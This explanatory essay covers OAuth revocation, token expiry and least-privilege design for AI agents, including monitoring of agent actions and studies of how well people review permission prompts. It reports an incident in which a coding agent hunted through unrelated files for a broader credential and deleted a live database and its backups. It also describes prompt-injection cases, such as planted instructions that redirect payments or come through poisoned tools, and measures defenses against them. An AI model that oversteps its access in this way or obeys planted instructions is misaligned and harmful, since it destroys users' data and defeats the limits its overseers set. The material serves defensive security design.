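RFC 7009, the 2013 OAuth standard for revocation, lets an application that no longer needs access send its token to a special address at the provider. The provider checks that it issued the token to that application, then invalidates the token. Under the standard, providers must support revoking refresh tokens and should support revoking access tokens too. If a provider supports both, revoking a refresh token should also end the access tokens that came from the same consent.

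Having the application send the revocation request works well when an honest application is shutting down or a user disconnects it properly. A malicious application has no reason to send the request, so the user or an administrator needs a separate control at the provider. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, describes one that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has added for its customers. A single page lists the applications connected to a customer's accounts, shows what each may do, and lets the customer revoke access. Cloudflare previously had no central place to see these applications.

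Revocation at the provider may still take time to reach the service the agent is using. Some access tokens contain a signed statement of what they permit, so a service can check the signature without contacting the provider. This is fast, but a service that doesn't also check for revocations will accept the token until it expires, perhaps an hour later. Griffiths and Wade made a similar compromise in System R. They expected people to use tables often and revoke access rarely, so the system checked a user's access to a table once per transaction, and a revocation took effect only when the transaction ended.

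Services can shorten the delay by sending each other notices. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in across services, has published the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile for this purpose. If a company's sign-in provider ends a user's session or learns that a credential has changed, it can send a signed notice to the other services the company uses. Each service then decides how to respond, for example by ending its own session or asking the user to sign in again. Services don't have to check with the provider at every request, but this protects only services that support the standard. A network failure can also delay a notice, so short-lived tokens are still a useful backup.

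RFC 7009 has no way to suspend a token and restore it later. A company that wants to pause an agent has to put an intermediary between the agent and the provider that keeps the token and can refuse calls. Pausing the agent doesn't help if a thief has already copied the token, because the thief can contact the provider directly. The company then has to revoke the token and ask the user for consent again.

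Some leaked tokens can be revoked automatically. Cloudflare has given its new access tokens a recognizable prefix and a checksum, a few extra characters that help software tell a real token from a random string. GitHub scans code for these tokens as developers upload it. If it finds one in a public repository, it notifies Cloudflare, which revokes the token and emails the owner. Hutchings and colleagues cite a count by the security company GitGuardian of more than 28 million secrets published in public GitHub repositories in a year. Automatic revocation can cut the time to notice a leak from months to minutes, but only if the leak is public and the token has the right format. For private repositories, GitHub tells the owner, who has to deal with it. The scan also can't detect that a token is too broad or that a user should never have approved it.

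During a security incident, an administrator may not know which grants are bad and may decide to revoke all of them. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes a control for this. Buildkite runs automated builds and tests of software, and its customers previously had to contact its support staff to do the same thing. The control covers less than an administrator in a hurry might assume:

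| Credential or access | After the administrator confirms |
|---|---|
| Existing OAuth access and refresh tokens, including the administrator's own | Revoked |
| OAuth connections used by Buildkite's command-line tool and its remote MCP server | Revoked |
| OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token | Still work |
| Personal API access tokens | Still work |
| Agent tokens, which connect the programs that run customers' builds | Still work |
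| Browser sessions | Still work |
| Access to other organizations | Still works |
| New OAuth authorizations | Work as usual |

If an administrator revoked OAuth access for the whole organization, an AI coding agent that connects through the remote MCP server would lose access, but an agent that a developer had given a personal API token would keep working. The revocation also runs in the background, so some tokens may still work after the administrator clicks the button.

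Buildkite's exclusions are reasonable for some incidents. Stopping the build programs as well could halt a company's software releases, and administrators will hesitate longer to use a more disruptive control. But the administrator needs to know which credentials remain and how to revoke them separately. Users also need to know which application caused the problem, because the control doesn't block new authorizations and an employee whose tool has stopped working can reconnect the same application a few minutes later.

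## The case for narrow capabilities

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies, along with the backups stored beside it. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It searched unrelated files, found an access token for the company's cloud provider, Railway, and used that instead.

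PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS founder Jer Crane as saying that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete storage volumes, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

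Nobody could have revoked the token in nine seconds, and an expiry date would have helped only if it had already passed. By Crane's account, the screen showed nothing that a more careful approver would have objected to. But if the token had covered only domains, the agent couldn't have deleted the database with it.

People who prioritize narrow capabilities expect approvers to make mistakes and others to notice them late, so they try to limit the damage each mistake can do. A smaller scope does this no matter how soon the misuse comes. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design that Cloudflare published in 2026, Silverlock observes that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter. Silverlock would instead make the agent's capability smaller, so that there is less to judge.

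### Least privilege and attenuation

Least privilege is the principle that each user and program should have only the permissions its job needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies it to agents at several levels. For example, an agent that answers customers' billing questions might see the mail and billing tools but not the shell. It could send mail only at the step where a reply is due, and only to the customer who wrote. The billing tool would return that customer's latest invoice with the card number removed. A translation helper would get the text of the reply but neither tool.

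Designers easily neglect to limit what a call may contain. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a task from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents' security, in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An instruction planted in the notice tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect payment 6 to an attacker's account. A rule that allows the tool by name permits both calls.

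Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one before using it or passing it on. A macaroon, for example, is a credential whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove any. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* limits each agent to the permissions that every link in its chain of delegation shares. Suppose a user who can read and edit two folders gives a planning agent read access to both. If the planner then tries to give a search agent read and edit access to one of them, the search agent can only read it.

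Attenuation also helps with the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Bucci and colleagues describe a compiler that runs with Bob's permissions. Alice tells it to write its output to a log that Bob may change but she may only read. The compiler overwrites the log and destroys billing records, because Bob's permissions allow it. An agent with access to many files runs the same risk whenever it acts on someone else's instructions. Bucci and colleagues propose that the holder of a broad permission first derive a capability for the one resource concerned, then use only that capability.

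A narrow tool doesn't help much if the agent can still use a broader one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites tests in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure. The PocketOS agent likewise looked for another credential when the first one failed.

### A ceiling for each task

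In Silverlock's design, a task gets its permissions before the agent starts:

1. A person writes a template once for each kind of task, such as "Reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel."
2. When a run begins, the system keeps only those permissions in the template that the person behind the task and the agent service both have. It then applies the rules of whoever owns the data. The result is the task's ceiling.
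3. The agent gets a credential that ends with the task and works only with a key held by the harness, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it. Renewing it can't extend the task's maximum length.
4. Before each action, the harness checks the complete request against the ceiling and, as in effect binding, runs exactly what it checked.

If the agent needs more access, someone has to authorize a new task. Silverlock gives no test results for the design, but Zhang's runtime, Agent libOS, enforces similar rules.

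In Agent libOS, an agent can pass on a grant unchanged or narrow it, but can't widen it. The operator can also set a ceiling for the task, and an action has to fall within both the grant and the ceiling. Suppose an agent has a standing grant to edit a whole repository, and its task is to correct the documentation. If the operator sets a ceiling that allows edits only in `docs/`, the agent can't edit the source code, even though its standing grant allows it. Any helper the agent starts gets the same ceiling or a lower one. If the agent asks for permission to edit the source code and the user says yes out of habit, the edit still fails because it falls outside the ceiling.

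A task ceiling can therefore limit the effects of both an old mistaken grant and a new careless approval, but only if the operator sets one. Without an explicit ceiling, Agent libOS still limits what the agent can request, but the operator can later grant permissions beyond those the agent started with.

Zhang tested the rule against widening by removing it for copies of a running agent. Without the rule, one unauthorized action out of 120 went through in 33 scripted tasks, compared with none out of 119 with it. The rule evidently works, but one action in a scripted test doesn't show how often the rule would matter in practice.

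### Registering a tool without authorizing it

If every agent in a company can use every tool in a shared registry, adding one tool expands what every agent can do. Suppose a company has 40 agents and adds a refund tool that three of them need. The other 37 can now issue refunds too, though nobody decided that they should.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker makes a routine-looking update to a shared tool. The tool still returns the expected data but adds hidden instructions, and within hours agents at dozens of unconnected organizations are processing them.

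A registry can instead control access agent by agent. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) describes a system that organizes agents like a company's staff. Every agent gets basic tools, but it can use email and outside services only if its profile includes permission. Sharma and Shah propose that the registry assign scopes, checks and audit rules to a newly discovered tool before any agent can use it.

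Separate lists would protect the 37 agents that don't need the refund tool. The three that do need it could still receive hidden instructions from it, so they need a check on what those instructions can make them do. *APEX* (2026) proposes such a check. Registering a tool with APEX records its inputs, its outputs and whether it can affect anything outside the agent, but gives no agent permission to use it. Permission comes from the user's task:

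1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract. The contract lists the permitted effects and where the details of each may come from, and it stays fixed for the rest of the task.
2. When the agent proposes an action with an outside effect, APEX looks for a clause that permits it and traces each detail back to an approved source. If either step fails, it refuses the action.
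3. APEX also plants decoy values in what the agent reads. If one turns up in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the task didn't call for.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the largest unpaid invoice to Dana, and someone has just registered a tool that uploads files. An invoice contains a hidden instruction to upload the customer list. The contract has no clause for uploads, so APEX blocks the upload.

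The researchers tested APEX on six sets of attacks, 5,486 cases in all. One set directly tested the separation of registration from authority. For this set, they paired each of 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker tools, added the attacker tool to the agent's tools, and planted an instruction to use it. Other sets covered malicious skills and skills that are harmless alone but harmful together.

| Kind of attack | Cases | Attacks that succeeded: without APEX | With APEX | User's task completed: without APEX | With APEX |
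|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacker tools | 2,040 | 59.8% | 0% | 71.2% | 85.1% |
| Instructions planted in skills | 180 | 28.9% | 0.6% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Harmful combinations of skills | 667 | 86.2% | 0% | 91.5% | 99.9% |

No attack succeeded in the other three sets either. When the researchers removed the contract check but kept the decoys, 57.6% of the attacks with new tools succeeded, almost as many as with no protection, so the contract was what stopped them. The best of the eight other safeguards tested on this set let 9.8% through, and the agent completed only 47% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 90% under APEX.

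The contract check blocked legitimate work in 218 of the 5,486 cases (4%), but in 36 of the 180 cases with planted instructions in skills (20%). It also can't handle a request such as "do the to-dos in this email", because the contract is complete before anyone opens the email. The guarantee holds only if the contract permits only what the user authorized and every outside action goes through a registered tool.

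### A mailbox token with four different limits

Suppose a thief copies the token of an agent that files suppliers' invoices every night. The mailbox holds 40,000 messages, 600 of them in the invoices folder, and the provider lets each account send 2,000 emails a day. These numbers are invented to illustrate how each limit changes the worst case.

| What the token permits | Messages the thief can read | Emails the thief can send in a day |
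|---|---|---|
| Everything in the mailbox | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Reading one folder, and sending | 600 | 2,000 |
| Reading one folder | 600 | 0 |
| Reading one folder, 50 requests of one message each | 50 | 0 |

Limiting the token to one folder is probably the most valuable change because it helps protect the owner's other accounts, a benefit the counts don't measure. A thief who can read the whole mailbox can ask other services to reset the owner's passwords, then open the reset links as they arrive. A limit of 50 requests wouldn't prevent this, since each reset takes only a request or two. The folder limit does, unless the owner's filters put reset emails in the invoices folder. Removing the token's permission to send email stops the thief from emailing customers false bank details in the owner's name.

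The limit should count messages rather than requests. If the service returns up to 100 messages per request, the thief can read the whole 600-message folder in six requests. If a limit of 50 messages resets every night, the thief can read the folder in twelve nights. Giving each night's run its own token, as Silverlock proposes, would hold the thief to 50 messages.

The folder limit cuts the number of exposed messages by 98.5% but doesn't make misuse less likely. The damage may fall by less, because invoices often contain bank details and could be the messages the thief most wants.

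### More requests and unforeseen needs

Narrow permissions, like short expiry periods, can lead to broad grants when users tire of the requests. Bucci and colleagues call this authority creep.

Silverlock's templates avoid this by having people approve a kind of task instead of each action. A job that runs every night for a year needs one approved template instead of 365 approvals. Actions inside the ceiling run without a prompt, and the system denies all others without asking anyone. Logs then help people correct the templates. If a permission goes unused over many successful runs, the system proposes removing it, and if the same denial keeps coinciding with failed work, it proposes adding one. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, because an unused permission may be there for rare emergencies and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

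Templates suit repetitive work better than new kinds of request. Conventional software follows steps set in advance, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, as Bucci and colleagues point out, so the minimum privileges it needs keep changing. Their example is an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky investment. A grant that names the payees and caps each payment would prevent this, but it would also block payment of the first bill from a new electricity company.

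Sharma and colleagues measured how much unneeded power existing safeguards leave open, and the drawbacks of narrowing it. For 97 AgentDojo tasks, they generated 10,471 tests of whether a safeguard would allow a particular tool call at a particular point in the task. They weighted the unneeded calls by potential harm, from 1 for a private, reversible action to 27 for an irreversible one that affects other people or money. Allowing each task's tools by name permitted 36% of the unneeded calls by weight. A list of exact arguments, taken from the benchmark's answer key, permitted 0.2%. The five real safeguards permitted 8% to 30%.

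Claude Code's auto mode was the most permissive, at 30%, which fits Silverlock's preference for smaller capabilities over smarter decisions. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to put each call in the agent's system prompt to get the agent to propose it, and the agent still never made some of the calls. Auto mode reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points.

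Some of the narrower safeguards reduced task completion far more, but how much depended on the design. Progent, which writes a list of permitted tools and arguments and revises it as results come in, left 10% open and let the agent complete as many tasks as it did with no safeguard. AC4A, which fixes its policy at the start, left 11% open and cut completion from 86% to 51%. When Progent was prevented from revising its list, it left 16% open and permitted about as many of the necessary calls as before. So it seems better to narrow permissions as the agent learns what it needs than to rely wholly on a guess at the start.

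### Services that offer only broad permissions

A user can't choose a narrow token if the service doesn't issue one, as PocketOS found with Railway. The usual solution is to have an intermediary hold the broad token, as in Karp's proposal, and offer the agent only a few specific operations.

Silverlock describes an operation that lets an agent post the results of a financial check without giving it a general power to send messages. The agent supplies only the reference number of a result that a trusted program has already checked and stored. The operation posts that result to one fixed channel, in a format that allows a status and some totals but no free text.

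Zhang did something similar for git. A rule that allows every git command permits more than it appears to, because git's options and settings can start other programs or send code elsewhere. Agent libOS offers separate operations for tasks such as inspecting changes, making branches and pushing to a server the repository already uses. It has none for cloning a repository or changing where code is pushed, so a person has to do those jobs another way.

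Someone has to write and maintain these operations for every service. The intermediary also still holds the broad token, so an attacker who breaks into it gets all of the token's power. Narrower tokens issued by the service itself would be safer.

### Harmless grants that combine

A skill that reads a private file and one that posts to a shared channel are each unremarkable, but together they can publish the file. An agent with 20 grants has 190 possible pairs, and a person who approves grants one at a time never looks at the pairs. The grants that combine may also belong to different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing, before deployment, how permissions held by several agents could combine across a company, so that designers can add approvals or remove permissions where the combination is dangerous.

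Another remedy is to limit an agent's next actions based on what it has read. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet and illustrates it with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. The task's ceiling also lets the agent open support cases with the processor and post a summary to the finance team.

1. The agent fetches the report. A policy marks the report as protected, so the harness doesn't pass it to the model yet.
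2. The system withdraws access to the processor and its support desk, leaving only the ledgers and the summary. It waits for the harness and the network controls to confirm the change.
3. The harness gives the model the report.
4. A planted note in one ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses. A direct network connection to the support desk fails too.

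Nobody can restore the withdrawn permissions during that task, so a user can't undo the protection with a careless approval. Agent libOS restricts agents in a similar way, using labels. When an agent combines data from several sources, the result takes the label of the most sensitive one, and each outside destination has a limit on what it may receive. Both methods will block some harmless work. Agent libOS, for instance, keeps a label even if the model appears not to have used the sensitive data.

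Some grants are dangerous in quantity, and a budget for the whole task limits how much they can be used. Agent libOS counts each helper's use against the budgets of the agent that started it and every agent above that one, so an agent allowed 50 requests gets 50 in total, however many helpers it starts.

Permissions remain difficult to combine when people share an agent. Suppose Alice and Bob share one, and only Alice may see revenue figures. The agent could use Alice's access to answer Bob's question. Limiting it to data both may see would prevent this but make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the problem end to end. Data can also leak if an attacker has compromised a destination that the task legitimately uses.

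Narrowing also has a limit when the job requires a dangerous permission. An agent that retires old databases has to be able to delete them. Restricting its grant to a single database protects the others, but if the company approved the wrong database, the agent can still delete it.

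## Do people catch bad grants, at renewal or afterwards?

Expiry works well only if people judge renewals carefully, and revocation works well only if someone notices a bad grant. People who favor expiry doubt that owners will look at old grants unless they have to, while those who favor revocation doubt that a monthly renewal prompt will get more thought than the prompts people already click through.

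Both doubts could be justified. No published trial seems to have tested renewal prompts for agents' permissions, so the evidence must come from other kinds of prompt, two large campaigns that misused access tokens, and older systems in which people gave software lasting permissions.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people judge an agent's requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the prompt's text was changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

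The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Having a person review every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

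One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and published them to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose customers' records were at risk would presumably read more closely. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. The test commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier for the classifier to catch. In Anthropic's March figures, it missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But the testers caught so few that developers who caught three times as many would still approve about 59% of the dangerous commands.

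Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

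Plans are a more informative comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people do read some requests and push back. But a user who rejects a plan probably wants the work done differently, which doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A grading model searched them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

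Renewal prompts could do better or worse than 13.6%. They could do better because they would appear less often than command prompts, so people might be less fatigued, and the harness could list what the agent had done with the permission so far. They could do worse because the testers' command was obviously dangerous, while a request to renew `python *` looks harmless and the owner has to imagine what it might permit.

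### Requests people have seen before

People seem to miss bad grants largely because they get used to permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had worried about permission requests at first but "stopped caring" once the agent kept making similar ones. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default.

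About 77% of respondents checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. A renewal request will often meet neither condition. The owner knows the tool and has already granted the permission, and as far as they can tell, nothing bad has happened since. Designers might get owners to check more carefully by showing what has changed since the last approval, such as a new publisher or a sudden rise in use.

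If a renewal prompt interrupts urgent work, the owner will probably approve it to get the job moving again. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of what the agent produced. A weekly list of grants about to expire would at least reach people when they weren't waiting for an agent.

These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media, and people tend to overrate how careful they are. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully. If Anthropic's testers were similar and only the careful readers ever caught the dangerous command, even those readers would have caught it less than three times in ten.

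Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. By that reasoning, a harness shouldn't renew a grant automatically just because the user has approved it five times before.

They also summarize an experiment by Yan that comes closer to testing standing permissions. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The experiment compared approving each action, having a model review the actions, and writing policies in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which put the decision off until the agent tried to act. A person then explicitly approved most of the overreach. This is some evidence against expecting a second look to be more careful than the first.

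### Careless renewals in the exposure model

The earlier model of how long mistaken grants last assumed that nobody renewed them. To add renewal, suppose that an owner who gets a renewal request for a harmful grant approves it with probability r. As before, let T be the length of each term and n the rate at which people notice harmful grants. Let M be the mean life of a harmful grant with expiry but no renewal.

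The grant lasts M days on average within its first term. It reaches the end of the term unnoticed with chance e^(-nT), and the owner then renews it with chance r. A renewed grant is in the same position as a new one, so its expected remaining life is the full average, A, again:

A = M + r e^(-nT) × A

Solving for A gives:

A = M / (1 - r e^(-nT))

If noticing takes 180 days on average and terms last 30 days, M is 27.6 days. If owners also approve harmful renewals as often as the testers approved the dangerous command (r = 0.864), mean life is about 103 days. At r = 0.95, roughly the testers' rate after 50 prompts, it is about 141 days. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's study didn't test renewals.

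| Length of term | Owner refuses every harmful renewal | Owner approves 86.4% | Owner approves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 41 days | 80 days |
| 30 days | 28 days | 103 days | 141 days |
| 180 days | 114 days | 167 days | 175 days |
| 365 days | 156 days | 176 days | 179 days |

*Mean life of a harmful grant that stays in use, if noticing takes 180 days on average. Without expiry it would be 180 days.*

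Expiry loses much of its benefit when users renew carelessly, but not all of it. A monthly renewal prompt that stops 13.6% of harmful grants catches about as many as users notice by chance in a month, which is 15% under these assumptions. If misuse takes a year on average, a 30-day expiry without renewals cuts the chance of misuse before the grant ends from 33% to 7%. With renewals, the chance is 22% at r = 0.864 and 28% at r = 0.95.

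The table holds r fixed as terms get shorter, which makes weekly renewals look better than they should. Someone with 30 grants in regular use would get 30 renewal prompts a month with monthly terms and about 130 with weekly ones, and the testers' results suggest that people take less care as prompts increase. Weekly terms at r = 0.97 give about the same mean life as monthly terms at r = 0.864, so switching from monthly to weekly makes harmful grants last longer only if the extra prompts lead people to approve more than 97% of harmful renewals. That seems possible, since the testers had reached 95% after 50 prompts.

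The formula has a less obvious weakness, which is that it counts every renewal as an independent chance to catch the mistake. An owner who saw nothing wrong with `python *` in March will probably renew it in April for the same reason. In the extreme case, 13.6% of owners refuse a harmful renewal the first time and the rest never refuse one. Mean life with 30-day terms is then 159 days, compared with 103 under the formula.

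Idle grants, by contrast, shorten the mean life of harmful grants, because they end at their first expiry date without a renewal request. If half of harmful grants were idle, the overall mean would be about 65 days at r = 0.864.

Software could also make the renewal decision. If a classifier caught harmful renewals as often as auto mode caught the testers' commands, a harmful grant would last about 30 days on average. That catch rate is optimistic, because a classifier can read what a command will do but mostly can't tell what an agent will do with a broad grant.

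### Who noticed the stolen Drift tokens

The case for revocation depends on people noticing bad grants when no prompt appears. Two recent campaigns give some idea of how well they do this. In the first, attackers stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors.

Drift's owner, Salesloft, makes software for sales teams. Many Salesloft customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept records of their own customers, so Drift's servers held OAuth tokens for those accounts. In August 2025 a thief used the tokens to copy the records. Google's security researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

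Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, gave Google's account of the theft. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published its own timeline, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's statement on how the intruder got in. Together they give these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder gets into Salesloft's account on GitHub and explores the Salesloft and Drift systems |
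| Not published | The intruder takes customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud servers |
| August 8 | First known use of the tokens on Salesforce accounts |
| August 9 | The intruder uses other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| August 12 | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| August 17 | The intruder copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
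| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| August 23 | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare |
| August 28 | Google confirms the misuse of the email tokens and announces that it has revoked them |

The Salesforce tokens were revoked 12 days after their first known misuse, and the email tokens up to 19 days after theirs. These intervals are not directly comparable with the 180 days in the model, because they start when the thief began to use the tokens, while the 180 days start when a grant becomes harmful.

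The revocation also came too late to prevent the theft. The intruder started taking customer data from Cloudflare within 22 hours of getting in and ran the main export, which took just over three minutes, four and a half days after entry. Salesloft revoked the token three days after that, and Cloudflare learned that it was affected another three days later. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text for its own access tokens, found 104 and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had used them.

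Cloudflare is a large company that sells security products, and its logs recorded the intruder's steps to the second. Its staff could reconstruct the attack even though the intruder had deleted the export job, but they did so only after the warning. Until then, Cloudflare had no indication that Salesloft's revocations on August 20 had anything to do with its own systems. A smaller customer with fewer people reading logs is unlikely to have done better.

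The published dates don't show how long the tokens were harmful. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft didn't explain how the intruder got into its GitHub account or what they did there. These reports also don't say when customers first connected Drift, so the time from grant to discovery is unknown for this theft, as it is for Vercel's.

A renewal prompt in July 2025 probably wouldn't have led customers to revoke the permission, because they would have seen a useful chat agent from a known supplier and had no reason to refuse. Renewal might still have helped if it had also replaced the token. Suppose the intruder copied the tokens in June and then lost access to Drift's servers. With monthly replacement, the copies would have stopped working before August 8, even if every customer had clicked "renew" without reading. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected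 services every week, which protects it in the same way without relying on anyone's judgment.

### EvilTokens

The customers in the Drift case had approved a legitimate product, but other grants are harmful from the start. Early in 2026, criminals who had bought a phishing service called EvilTokens tricked people into authorizing access to their work accounts through Microsoft's genuine sign-in page.

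Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' accounts for intruders, saw the first case on February 19 and two more on February 24. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2026), Jamie Levy of Huntress describes these as the kind of individual alerts that don't immediately cause alarm. On March 2 the company saw a wave of odd sign-ins at dozens of organizations at once, coming from a narrow range of internet addresses, and began investigating. By March 19 it had counted 344 affected organizations. The refresh tokens could last up to 90 days.

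So a company whose business is looking for such signs took 11 days to get from the first sign to suspecting a pattern. Much of the damage happens faster. Microsoft found that in some cases the attackers registered a new device within ten minutes of getting in, to keep their access for longer. In others they waited several hours before copying email or setting up rules to redirect it. A monthly expiry or a weekly check by an attentive owner would have been too late.

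The victims had little reason to notice the bad grants. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, the security company Reco writes that they completed their usual sign-in and left believing they had verified something routine. The tokens stayed valid for weeks or months, depending on each organization's settings, and according to Reco, only explicit revocation or a policy requiring new consent ended the access. Reco does not report how long individual grants lasted, and it sells software that finds and revokes them. Among other measures, it recommends queuing grants more than 30 days old for renewed consent, which combines expiry with revocation.

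Huntress blocked sign-ins from the addresses involved, but in April it began to see similar attacks from another hosting company's addresses. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) counts 26 critical incidents from that source between July 3 and July 27, after activity had begun to fall. New mistaken grants were still appearing months after the technique became known.

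EvilTokens was noticed because of its scale. Levy's example is one address appearing at 50 organizations in the same week, which can't be a blip. A thief who used one token on one mailbox would leave a single alert like those in February, which nobody found remarkable at first. Public cases therefore probably overstate how well people notice bad grants, since the quiet thefts don't become public. The person who approved the grant has the narrowest view of anyone involved, and these cases suggest that bad grants are easiest to notice for those who can see many customers at once, such as an identity provider or a monitoring company.

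In the renewal model, if owners never noticed a harmful grant on their own, a permanent grant would last until someone discovered its misuse. Monthly renewals with r at 0.864 would end it after about 221 days on average. That is slow, but it would work even if the thief did nothing conspicuous.

Companies might catch more bad grants if they monitored them. Material Security, which sells software for monitoring OAuth grants, reported a survey of security leaders in another contributed article in The Hacker News. In the survey, 80% called unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk, but 45% of organizations did nothing to monitor them at scale and 33% used manual methods such as spreadsheets. The article doesn't say how many people answered, and the company benefits from alarming results.

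### Older evidence from Google accounts and Ethereum

People were giving software lasting permissions long before they used AI agents. In the Google study, Balash and colleagues asked people which of their connected apps they wanted to keep, which is close to a renewal prompt.

Participants' answers depended largely on usefulness. They were about six times as likely to keep an app if they had used it recently, and about six times as likely if they thought it beneficial. Scope also mattered somewhat, since they were nearly six times as likely to want an app removed if they wanted to change which data it could access. Oddly, they worried most about apps that could see their personal information, and less about apps that could read or change email, contacts or files. Some trusted an app because Google let it connect.

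If agent owners decide in the same way, renewals will mostly remove grants they no longer use, which automatic removal after disuse can do without asking anyone. Drift's customers would have kept Drift because they were still using it.

Nearly all the participants (95%) said they wanted a reminder to review their apps at least once a year. Balash and colleagues suggest that Google could require users to reapprove apps yearly, an interval meant to avoid too much disruption. In the renewal model, though, yearly terms reduce mean life only from 180 days to 176 if r is 0.864. Terms short enough to make a real difference would require much more patience from users.

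Ethereum, a public blockchain, provides evidence of people's actions as well as their statements. An application can't spend a user's tokens (digital assets) until the user approves a maximum amount. The approval lasts until the application has spent that amount or the user changes it, and setting the amount to zero revokes the approval. Each new approval requires a fee, so applications tend to request an unlimited amount once.

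Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, collected 25.4 million approvals made up to July 2021 and found that 60% were unlimited. In 2,475 of about 1.5 million patterns of approving and spending (0.2%), users approved only what they needed and had it spent promptly.

In February 2021 a thief exploited a programming mistake in an application called Furucombo and took more than $15 million in tokens that users had approved the application to spend. Furucombo was legitimate, so a user who read its request carefully would have found nothing malicious in it.

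The software's design is partly responsible for this. All 22 applications that Wang and colleagues examined requested unlimited approval. Of the 31 application and wallet screens they checked, only three explained what an approval was and only five let the user change the amount. Users mostly accepted what the software presented. This suggests that, for agents, the default lifetime and scope on a prompt will matter more than how carefully the user answers it. However, the figures are five years old, and people who used digital assets in 2021 may not resemble office workers connecting an agent to a mailbox.

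### A field trial and published dates

A company that makes agents could measure r directly in a trial that randomly assigns consenting users' saved rules to expire after 7, 30 or 90 days, or never. The trial should not plant harmful grants in real accounts, and it wouldn't need to, because so many users already have rules like `python *` that are plainly too broad. It would record how often users renewed broad and narrow rules, and how many users replaced a broad rule with a narrower one. It should also count the users who got annoyed and switched off permission checks, since they would end up with less protection than before.

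Such a trial would need only about 175 decisions on overly broad rules in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 13.6% and 5%. A second comparison could test whether people decide better when the prompt lists what the agent has done with the permission.

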